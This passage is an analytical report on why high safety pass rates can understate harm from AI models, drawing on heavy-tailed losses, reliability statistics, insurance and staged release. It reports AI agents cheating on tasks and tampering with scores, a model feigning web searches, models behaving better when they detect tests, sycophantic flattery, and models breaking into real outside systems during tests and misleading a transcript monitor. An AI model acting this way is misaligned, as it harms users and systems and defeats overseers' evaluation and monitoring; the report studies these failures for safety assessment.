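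Insurers can avoid this problem by limiting what they pay. Trout and colleagues say that current policies typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars and exclude events such as large outages at model providers. A limit makes the insurer's expected payment finite whatever the value of α, but the customer still bears losses above the limit. In the example with α = 1.2, only 0.4% of losses exceed $1 million, yet a policy with that limit would leave a third of expected losses uninsured, and a $10 million limit would still leave 21% uninsured.

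Insurers can cover a risk even when there are few past claims. Trout and colleagues note that insurers accurately priced accidents at nuclear power plants by the 1970s despite having very little data, and credit this partly to engineers and on-site inspections. Insurers could likewise inspect agents' permissions and safeguards. This would work better for losses at one company than for a failure shared across the market. Trout and colleagues think the largest shared failures will need government support.

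### What agent tests measure

Safety tests of agents usually report how often something goes wrong. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

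As with Models A and B in the first section, Astra's lower rate of cheating means less total harm unless each instance does about 79 times as much harm on average as one by Gemini 3.8 Flash. That could happen if companies give the two models different access. A business might trust the more reliable model with its payment system and use the other only for drafts, and cheating in the payment system could easily do more than 79 times as much harm as cheating on a draft.

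Each run with cheating also counts equally toward the rate, although the consequences can be very different. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. At a real company, a similar mistake could waste a few minutes of computing time or make the team miss a product launch, depending on whether the team could recreate the file. An agent that tampers with its own score might do no harm, or might lead a company to release faulty software.

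According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat at the same rate, because they may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviews each run can miss cases.

Xu and colleagues come closer to putting a price on damage by estimating the expected insurance claim in dollars. Their method classifies each action in an agent's log and combines the result with the value of the customer's assets. The same log can therefore lead to a low estimate for a customer with read-only access and a high one for a financial company. In 25,000 simulated runs, charging everyone the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per run, compared with $569 for prices based on the log and the customer.

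The method may predict real losses less precisely than this, because fixed rules generated the "true" losses from the same kinds of information that the better prices used. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels without changes, which suggests the rules are reasonable but doesn't test them against actual claims. The tail of the estimated losses also depends on the severities and policy limits that the researchers assumed. Insurers could replace these with claims data once they have some.

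### Cutting off the tail

Developers can limit severity directly by restricting an agent's permissions, capping its spending, keeping backups it can't reach and making its actions reversible. These limits help most when the tail is heavy. In the insurance example, a control that capped every loss at $1 million would affect only one failure in 250, but it would cut the expected loss by a third, as much as preventing a third of all failures. If losses were exponential with the same average, the control would make practically no difference to the expected loss. It would not change the pass rate under either distribution.

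The control has to be hard to get around. Suppose it holds losses to $1 million nine times in ten and fails the tenth time. Losses above $1 million become ten times rarer, but they still follow a power law with α = 1.2. The one-in-200-year largest loss falls from $38 million to $5.6 million, still more than five times the intended limit. PocketOS had backups, but the command that deleted the database deleted them too. A backup that needs separate credentials would protect against that mistake.

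Each kind of limit also leaves some losses uncovered. A cap of $500 per purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases, so if 10,000 agents each make one wrongful purchase because of the same flaw, the total can reach $5 million. A spending cap also doesn't stop an agent from deleting data or giving harmful advice. Backups can restore deleted files, but they can't undo a leak, and a business may be unable to operate while its files are being restored. Delayed deletion, which Railway extended after the PocketOS incident, gives people time to notice a mistake, but no similar delay can undo an injury or the disclosure of a confidential message.

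Requiring human approval for risky actions can cover more kinds of harm, but agents then save less time. Xu and colleagues propose stepping in only when this is expected to reduce claims by more than it costs. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, again using losses calculated by rule. But choosing which actions to review is difficult. In a separate check on 5,000 logs, their risk score ranked a more dangerous run above a safer one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

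Limits on individual agents do little to contain a failure that affects many customers at once. If 100,000 businesses each limit their losses to $1 million, a shared flaw could still cost up to $100 billion. Trout and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that would slow or isolate large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Competing companies would need to cooperate on these, and stopping agents that businesses depend on could itself cause losses.

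## What a high pass rate proves about harm

A model can pass nearly all its safety tests and still do serious harm after release. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below three divided by the number of test cases.
2. People use a released model far more often than evaluators test it.
3. Expected harm is the failure rate times the average severity of a failure, and a pass rate doesn't measure severity.
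4. If severity has a heavy tail, the few failures in a test usually make the average failure look less costly than it is.

A high pass rate alone therefore doesn't show that expected harm is low. This doesn't mean that harm is high or that a lower pass rate would be better. Only the last premise involves heavy tails, and it is conditional because nobody has measured the tail of harm from AI failures.

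### The rule of three

If each test case independently has a chance p of failing, all n cases pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because ln 20 ≈ 3. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of n cases, so if all n cases pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

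*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this limit, about 3.7/n, for the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It also searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on that chance if the classifier labels the answers correctly. Proving a useful upper bound in the same way would require accounting for nearly all of the model's possible answers.

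The rule applies to independent cases. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten alike, the test has only 100 independent cases and the limit is 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this dependence by letting the chance of failure differ right after a failure.

Sampling the same prompt again is also a poor substitute for new prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three samples, while several prompts failed all three times. Three clean samples of a prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

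We can also measure what a clean test shows by comparing the hypothesis that the model never fails with the hypothesis that it fails at a given rate r. A clean test of n cases multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 1/(1 − r)^n.

| Failure rate under the rival hypothesis | Factor by which 1,000 clean tests favor the perfect model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 |
| 0.3% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 |
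| 0.01% | 1.1 |
| One in a million | 1.001 |

Passing 1,000 tests without a failure is overwhelming evidence against a 1% failure rate but practically no evidence against a rate of one in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a boundary between harm rates that testing can rule out and those it can't. Above a certain harm rate, which falls as 1/n for n tests, a clean benchmark is even stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below a certain rate, no benchmark of feasible size can establish safety to the chosen standard.

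### Testing compared with use

Reliability engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and railways. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge of its failure rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

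t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the same formula gives a 0.1% chance that the next million uses will all go well. The predicted wait for the first failure has a power-law tail with α = 1, but it would be exponentially distributed if the observer knew the failure rate.

Civil aircraft systems often had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To confirm this, an observer with no prior knowledge would need to see about a billion hours without such a failure. In the early 1990s, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single test unit would run for over a million years on average before failing.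 With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, the fitted trend reached the target only after 23 bugs had been fixed, and finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. They explain that progress slows because frequent faults appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold.

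The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real use. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Language models are closer to the flight-control case. Developers can run many tests at once, but each test takes about as much computing as a similar real query, so matching a popular service's volume would take about as much computing as running the service.

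According to Angell and colleagues, people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean three million daily failures, and showing that the rate is below one failure a day would take three billion tests without a single failure. The worst-query forecasts described earlier are meant to estimate such low rates by extrapolating from fewer tests.

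*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the measured failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures will occur after release. It says that this assumes independent queries, but correlation between queries doesn't change the expected number of failures, only how much the actual number varies. The calculation requires the average failure rate to be the same in testing and use. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation with three definitions, the broadest of which includes gibberish.

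The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, compared the testing needed for events of different severity.

| Event | Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match that rate | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
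| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The first column of mileages follows the rule of three, at 95% confidence. The last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need one month to cover the 1.6 million miles for crashes and 12.5 years for the 275 million for deaths. Test driving can therefore establish the rate of common, mostly minor events long before that of the worst ones. The same is true when the harm from failures follows a power law. With α = 1.1, failures at least 1,000 times as harmful are about 2,000 times rarer, so ruling them out takes about 2,000 times as many tests.

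### What prior evidence adds

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its test mileage. Engineers usually have other reasons for confidence, such as simulations or a backup system simple enough to check thoroughly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines such evidence with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what they can justify, for example 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence after testing.

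Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the car meets an engineering goal ε, and let p be the less demanding failure rate that the test has to establish. With no failures, the worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above p. Reaching 95% confidence then takes

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

clean miles. To match the human death rate with a goal 100 times lower, this comes to 69 million miles when θ is 90% and 476 million when θ is 10%, compared with 275 million in the RAND report. When θ is 95%, it comes to zero. So the assumptions made before the test can matter more than the test.

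The saving can also disappear after a failure. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, with a stricter target and one death, their method required 3.9 billion miles even with 90% initial confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

Evidence from one version or environment carries over only partly to another. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles in one city. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more test driving. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles in the second city, and at 80%, about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, increasing the number in the old one from zero to 1,000 raised confidence only from 84% to 90%, and the gain was levelling off. Developers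 update language models often, and they face this problem with each new version.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify strong enough initial confidence. For example, if a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, an observer with no other information should give the next one only an 11/12 (92%) chance of success. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, one of the researchers behind the Bayesian calculation agrees that strong claims are still hard to prove. These methods can reduce the testing needed to establish a failure rate, but they don't estimate how much harm each failure causes.

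### Two models with different costs

Model A from the first section fails on 1% of uses, and Model B fails on 0.1%. If each of A's failures costs $10, its expected harm is $0.10 per use. Suppose the costs of B's failures follow a power law with a minimum of $10 and α = 1.1. B's average failure then costs $110, so its expected harm is $0.11 per use, slightly more than A's.

An evaluator would probably not discover this even by measuring the cost of every failure exactly. B's median failure costs only about $19. A test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no B failures at all. A test of 10,000 would contain about ten, and half the time the costliest of ten is below $117. When the costliest is $117, the ten failures cost about $35 on average, and the evaluator would estimate B's expected harm at 3.5 cents per use, about a third of A's. B's failures would average more than $100 each,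 enough to make B look worse than A, in only about one such test in ten.

More testing barely helps. A million tests would produce 1,000 failures, and the same calculation would then give an average of $61. The typical average would pass $100 only after about 40 billion failures.

Test records can also hide differences between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a car's safety monitor, which decides whether to intervene. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. The paper shows that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

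As the first section showed, B does more harm than A only if α is below 1.11. At α = 1.5, B's average failure costs $30, and its expected harm is less than a third of A's. B can also lose most of its tenfold advantage and still do less harm than A. At α = 1.2, its average failure costs $60, so it does 40% less harm than A rather than 90% less.

### Tests that are harder than ordinary use

Safety tests contain a much larger share of harmful requests than ordinary use does, so they can greatly overstate how often a model fails. If 1% of real queries resemble the test and the other 99% never cause a failure, a failure rate of at most 0.3% on the test means at most 0.003% in use, or 30 failures per million queries instead of 3,000. Angell and colleagues used leading questions because they accept that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing a sycophantic or invented answer.

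This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the comparison between A and B. Dividing both failure rates by 100 divides both models' expected harm by 100, so B's expected harm is still slightly higher.

A test containing only harmful requests also gives no direct evidence that the other 99% of queries are safe. Engineers can often assume a structure that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable scale of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee. A model that refuses every request for a weapon could still give a patient the wrong dose.

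Models are unusually likely to make dangerous errors on some ordinary questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models got the same clinical question wrong, and 33 of them made a high-risk error. Failing one question in a 200-question test lowers a model's pass rate by half a percentage point, however often doctors ask that question. If it made up 5% of real questions, the model would fail on about 5% of uses because of that question alone. Checking one model's answer against another's wouldn't help much when nearly all the models make the same mistake.

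### Test cases that evaluators choose

Evaluators usually choose test cases instead of drawing them at random from future queries. The rule of three requires random sampling, so its figure of 3,000 failures in a million is not a valid limit on failures in use. This doesn't make the pass rate more reassuring, because without random sampling there is no statistical reason to expect a similar rate after release.

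Deliberately chosen tests can still be better evidence than random ones. Kaur shows that the value of a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depends on how much more often it succeeds against a dangerous model than a safe one. Suppose an exercise succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. An exercise that succeeds against 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones succeeds more often, but finding nothing only doubles the odds. A careful search can therefore reveal more about a one-in-a-million failure than 1,000 random queries, provided the testers know how often the search would find a real problem.

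Developers can undermine this evidence by fixing the failures they find and running the same test again, since the new pass rate may be 100% only because they fixed the cases in the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes Littlewood and Wright's safer rule for tests on random cases. When deciding how many more cases to run, the assessor still counts the old failures and assumes that the fix made no difference. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system less reliable.

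### Limits on the largest loss

Safeguards and limited capability can each cap the harm from a failure. Even without them, the harm can't exceed the total of everything there is to lose. The table shows what happens to Model B if every loss above a fixed maximum is reduced to that maximum. Model A's expected harm stays at $0.10 per use.

| Largest possible loss | B's average cost per failure | B's expected harm per use |
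|---|---|---|
| $100 | $31 | $0.031 |
| $1,000 | $47 | $0.047 |
| $1 million | $78 | $0.078 |
| $1 billion | $94 | $0.094 |
| $100 billion | $100 | $0.100 |
| No limit | $110 | $0.110 |

B is worse than A only if a single failure can cost more than $100 billion. That is implausible for nearly all uses of AI today, so B, the model with the higher pass rate, is safer in this example. But pass rates can still exaggerate the difference. B fails a tenth as often as A, but if a single failure can cost at most $1 billion, B's expected harm is only 6% lower.

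A tight limit on the harm a single failure can do makes pass rates much more reliable for comparing two models. If the worst failure of either model does less than ten times as much harm as the mildest failure of either, a model that fails a tenth as often must do less expected harm, however harm is distributed among the failures. Evidence for such a limit has to come from the system's design, such as the spending caps and protected backups discussed in the previous section.

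Limited capability is a less dependable cap on losses. A model that can't yet carry out a complicated fraud may be able to after an upgrade, and a company may give it access to more valuable systems. Either change can raise the largest possible loss without lowering the pass rate.

### When a pass rate is informative

Suppose a company wants a model to sort 20,000 customer emails a year. It tests the model on 3,000 emails drawn at random from the past year and finds no mistakes, so it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If a misdirected email costs at most $50 and next year's emails are similar, the company can expect no more than 20 mistakes and $1,000 in losses that year. In this case, the company needs to know little beyond the pass rate.

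The test would still be useful if the model made some mistakes. If it made 30 in 3,000, a pass rate of 99%, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 0.7% to 1.4%, or 140 to 280 mistakes a year. At $50 each, these would cost at most $14,000 a year, which the company could compare with the cost of having people sort the emails.

This works because there are enough test cases and they are representative. If the company had tested only English emails and a tenth of its customers wrote in other languages, the test would not rule out 2,000 mistakes a year. The limit on severity matters just as much. If one misdirected email in a thousand contained a legal notice whose loss would cost $1 million, the average mistake would cost over $1,000, and the expected loss from 20 mistakes a year would exceed $20,000.

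Wider use doesn't change the expected harm per use, but it raises the total, so an evaluator needs more evidence before accepting it. After 1,000 tests without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 95% chance of no failures in only about the next 53 uses. A gradual release can supply some of the missing evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which developers start with a small deployment and expand it as safe use accumulates. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) similarly argues that the remaining uncertainty may be tolerable at release if developers can rely on feedback to reduce it quickly.

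Gradual release works best against failures that happen often enough to learn from and cost little enough to tolerate. If losses have no upper limit, Model B has a failure that costs more than $1 million only about once in 300 million uses, but these failures account for nearly a third of its expected harm. A trial of a million uses would almost certainly include none of them.

The pass rate also stops being a guide to harm if someone is trying to make the model fail. Ordinary users may rarely send a query that a random test missed, but an attacker who found it could send it a million times or publish it for others to use.

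## Test results before release compared with events after it

A model can do more harm after release than its tests suggested because more people use it, they use it differently, its failures have worse consequences, or nobody tested for the harmful behavior. A heavy tail in severity explains the difference only if a few extreme losses account for most of the harm. None of the cases below clearly meets that condition. Most have a simpler explanation, and nobody has measured the losses in the others.

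### An update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

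None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The trial couldn't make up for this, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. A larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI suspects that user approval also contributed to the problem during training, where a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

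The change showed up in ordinary conversations, not just in the tail, so even a small test could have found it. For example, if the share of sycophantic answers had risen from 5% to 15%, comparing 140 conversations from each version would have detected the difference 80% of the time.

The number of ChatGPT users and the change in how they used it made the mistake more serious. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, and the company acknowledged that people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. OpenAI published no estimate of the total harm, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a few users suffered most of it.

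### Small percentages of many users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, this means 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

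These percentages describe the users, not how often the model answered them badly. If the model gave a seriously harmful answer to one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, that would be 1,200 people a week, but only 0.00015% of all users. The count is large because so many people use the model, and it would be just as large if every harmful answer did the same amount of damage.

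Severity could still vary enormously, since one bad answer might upset someone and another might contribute to a death. OpenAI's figures don't cover outcomes. OpenAI says a California court has grouped some mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. Such cases can provide evidence only about harms that lead to a lawsuit.

The shares are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users will report 0.17%. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

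Before release, OpenAI tests its models on conversations it selects because they are likely to produce bad answers. It cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. For an update to GPT-5, the table therefore compares the improvement on these tests with the estimated improvement in use.

| Type of conversation | Bad answers on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in use |
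|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests showed the right direction of change in all three areas, but in two of them they showed a larger improvement than OpenAI later estimated. The comparison is rough because, for self-harm and suicide, the reduction estimated in actual use also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced, and both columns depend on the company's own definition of a good answer. Clinicians who judged the same answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

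### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Tests predict failure rates much better when they use a representative sample of ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. Automated graders checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers used the share of answers with each kind as the forecast. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the newer model.

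Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the types of misbehavior that both methods cover, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

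The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall. Replaying conversations was more useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better forecast for eight of those 11 kinds of misbehavior.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A behavior that common should appear about 35 times in 100,000 answers, so the error wasn't a tail effect. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the test setup and the real product. They estimate that with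 a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That remaining error comes from the changed mix of conversations, which mattered less than the setup in these releases. Even much older conversations gave useful forecasts, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. But the mix could change more abruptly when a model gains new abilities, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming their method would handle that. Misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's release than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

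Replayed conversations also have the advantage that models rarely recognize them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass a traditional test, however many cases it contains, and still fail in use.

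The study measured only how often misbehavior occurs. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and traffic from coding agents, where a single failure may do far more harm. Each replay produces only one new answer, so replays could miss harm that builds up over many messages. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but OpenAI says that recognizing risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

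Replaying past conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The chance that it would is about 10%. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does for the outputs to a single query. That would still miss failures that no past conversation could trigger.

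### Tests that caused the event

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses, a model trying to pick out the real transcript did no better than chance.

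Tests can damage real systems even when no AI agent is involved. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on testing changes to online services, describes how replayed requests repeatedly triggered a hidden fault in a shared ranking service and forced parts of it to restart. The remedy was to send test traffic to isolated copies of the service. Over 90 days, these copies had over 200,000 abnormal shutdowns, none of which directly affected the processes serving real users.

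Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had more serious consequences, and the harm came from the tests themselves rather than from a release. In these tests, a model tries to break into a practice system. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The company believes none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

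Anthropic found the first three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, so by this measure about 99.996% of runs passed. But when the company recreated one of the situations in a simulation, the model from the most worrying incident took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. The pass rate was high mainly because few runs put the models in such a situation.

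Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The cause was therefore an untested situation in which failure was likely. The incidents show how unevenly failures can be spread across situations, but they do not show how heavy the tail of losses is, because the assessment does not estimate the damage in money.

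It's also unclear how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. The models ran without the safeguards that protect released products, and Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out a cyberattack. In the simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

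### When the worst events are too rare to count

Self-driving cars are in use, so researchers can count crashes instead of predicting them. At the human rates in Kalra and Paddock's report, 100 million miles of driving would involve about 77 reported injuries and one death. A fleet twice as safe would have about 38 injuries, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths would provide much weaker evidence, because the safer fleet would have a 58% chance of causing none over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 34% chance.

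Deaths would be hard to compare even if severity had a light tail. A heavy tail would add another problem. For example, if a faulty software update could make thousands of cars crash on the same day, records of separate, mostly minor crashes over many millions of miles would help little in estimating the size of such an event.

Assessors can't compare models by counting the AI catastrophes they have caused, so they have to rely on other arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed.

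METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to training in good behavior, and they judged the evidence in the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

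This sets a limit on severity that holds however often the model misbehaves, which a pass rate can't do. The limit applies only to catastrophes, though, and the same company's models were capable enough to break into real systems.

Neither the review nor testing had established the limit. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

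A limit of this kind can also go out of date quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low in February and raised it to low in the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different risk, the automation of AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic danger but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

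Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length would nearly double between mid-July, the date of the models METR assessed, and October 20, when METR published its first review.

### What staged release and monitoring can measure

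A staged release, described in the previous section, extends testing to larger samples and real users. This requires monitoring real use for failures at every stage. The table shows the rule-of-three bound for stages of different sizes and the chance that each stage would reveal a failure that happens once in 10 million uses.

| Stage | Uses | Limit on failures per million uses if none appear | Chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure |
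|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.01% |
| Replayed conversations | 100,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Limited release | 1 million | 3 | 10% |
| Wide release | 100 million | 0.03 | Over 99.9% |

These limits assume that each sample represents later use and that the developer recognizes every failure. The limits double if monitoring catches only half of the failures, and they don't apply to failures that nobody is looking for. For example, GPT-4o's update went through a limited trial that didn't measure the problem found after release.

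Monitoring can also miss the most serious cases, or not be running at all. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior in its incidents. But a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't cover its human feedback platforms for eleven months, while people there generated about 133 million exchanges. A developer can't count exchanges that its filters never examined as evidence of safety.

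When monitoring works, withdrawing a model early can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses, and the loss from each failure follows the power law from the insurance example, with α = 1.2 and an average of $60,000. Over 100 million uses, the model would fail about 1,000 times and cost $60 million on average. If the developer notices the first failure and withdraws the model immediately, the expected loss falls to $60,000. The chance of at least one failure costing more than $1 million falls from 98% to 0.4%.

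That 0.4% is the chance that the first failure costs more than $1 million, and neither a smaller first stage nor faster monitoring changes it. If losses had the same average but followed an exponential distribution, the chance would be about one in 17 million. A small first stage does limit the damage from a flaw that harms many users a little. If OpenAI had limited the GPT-4o update to 1% of users for those few days, it would have exposed about 5 million weekly users instead of up to 500 million. But one agent with access to a valuable system can cause a very large loss even during a trial.

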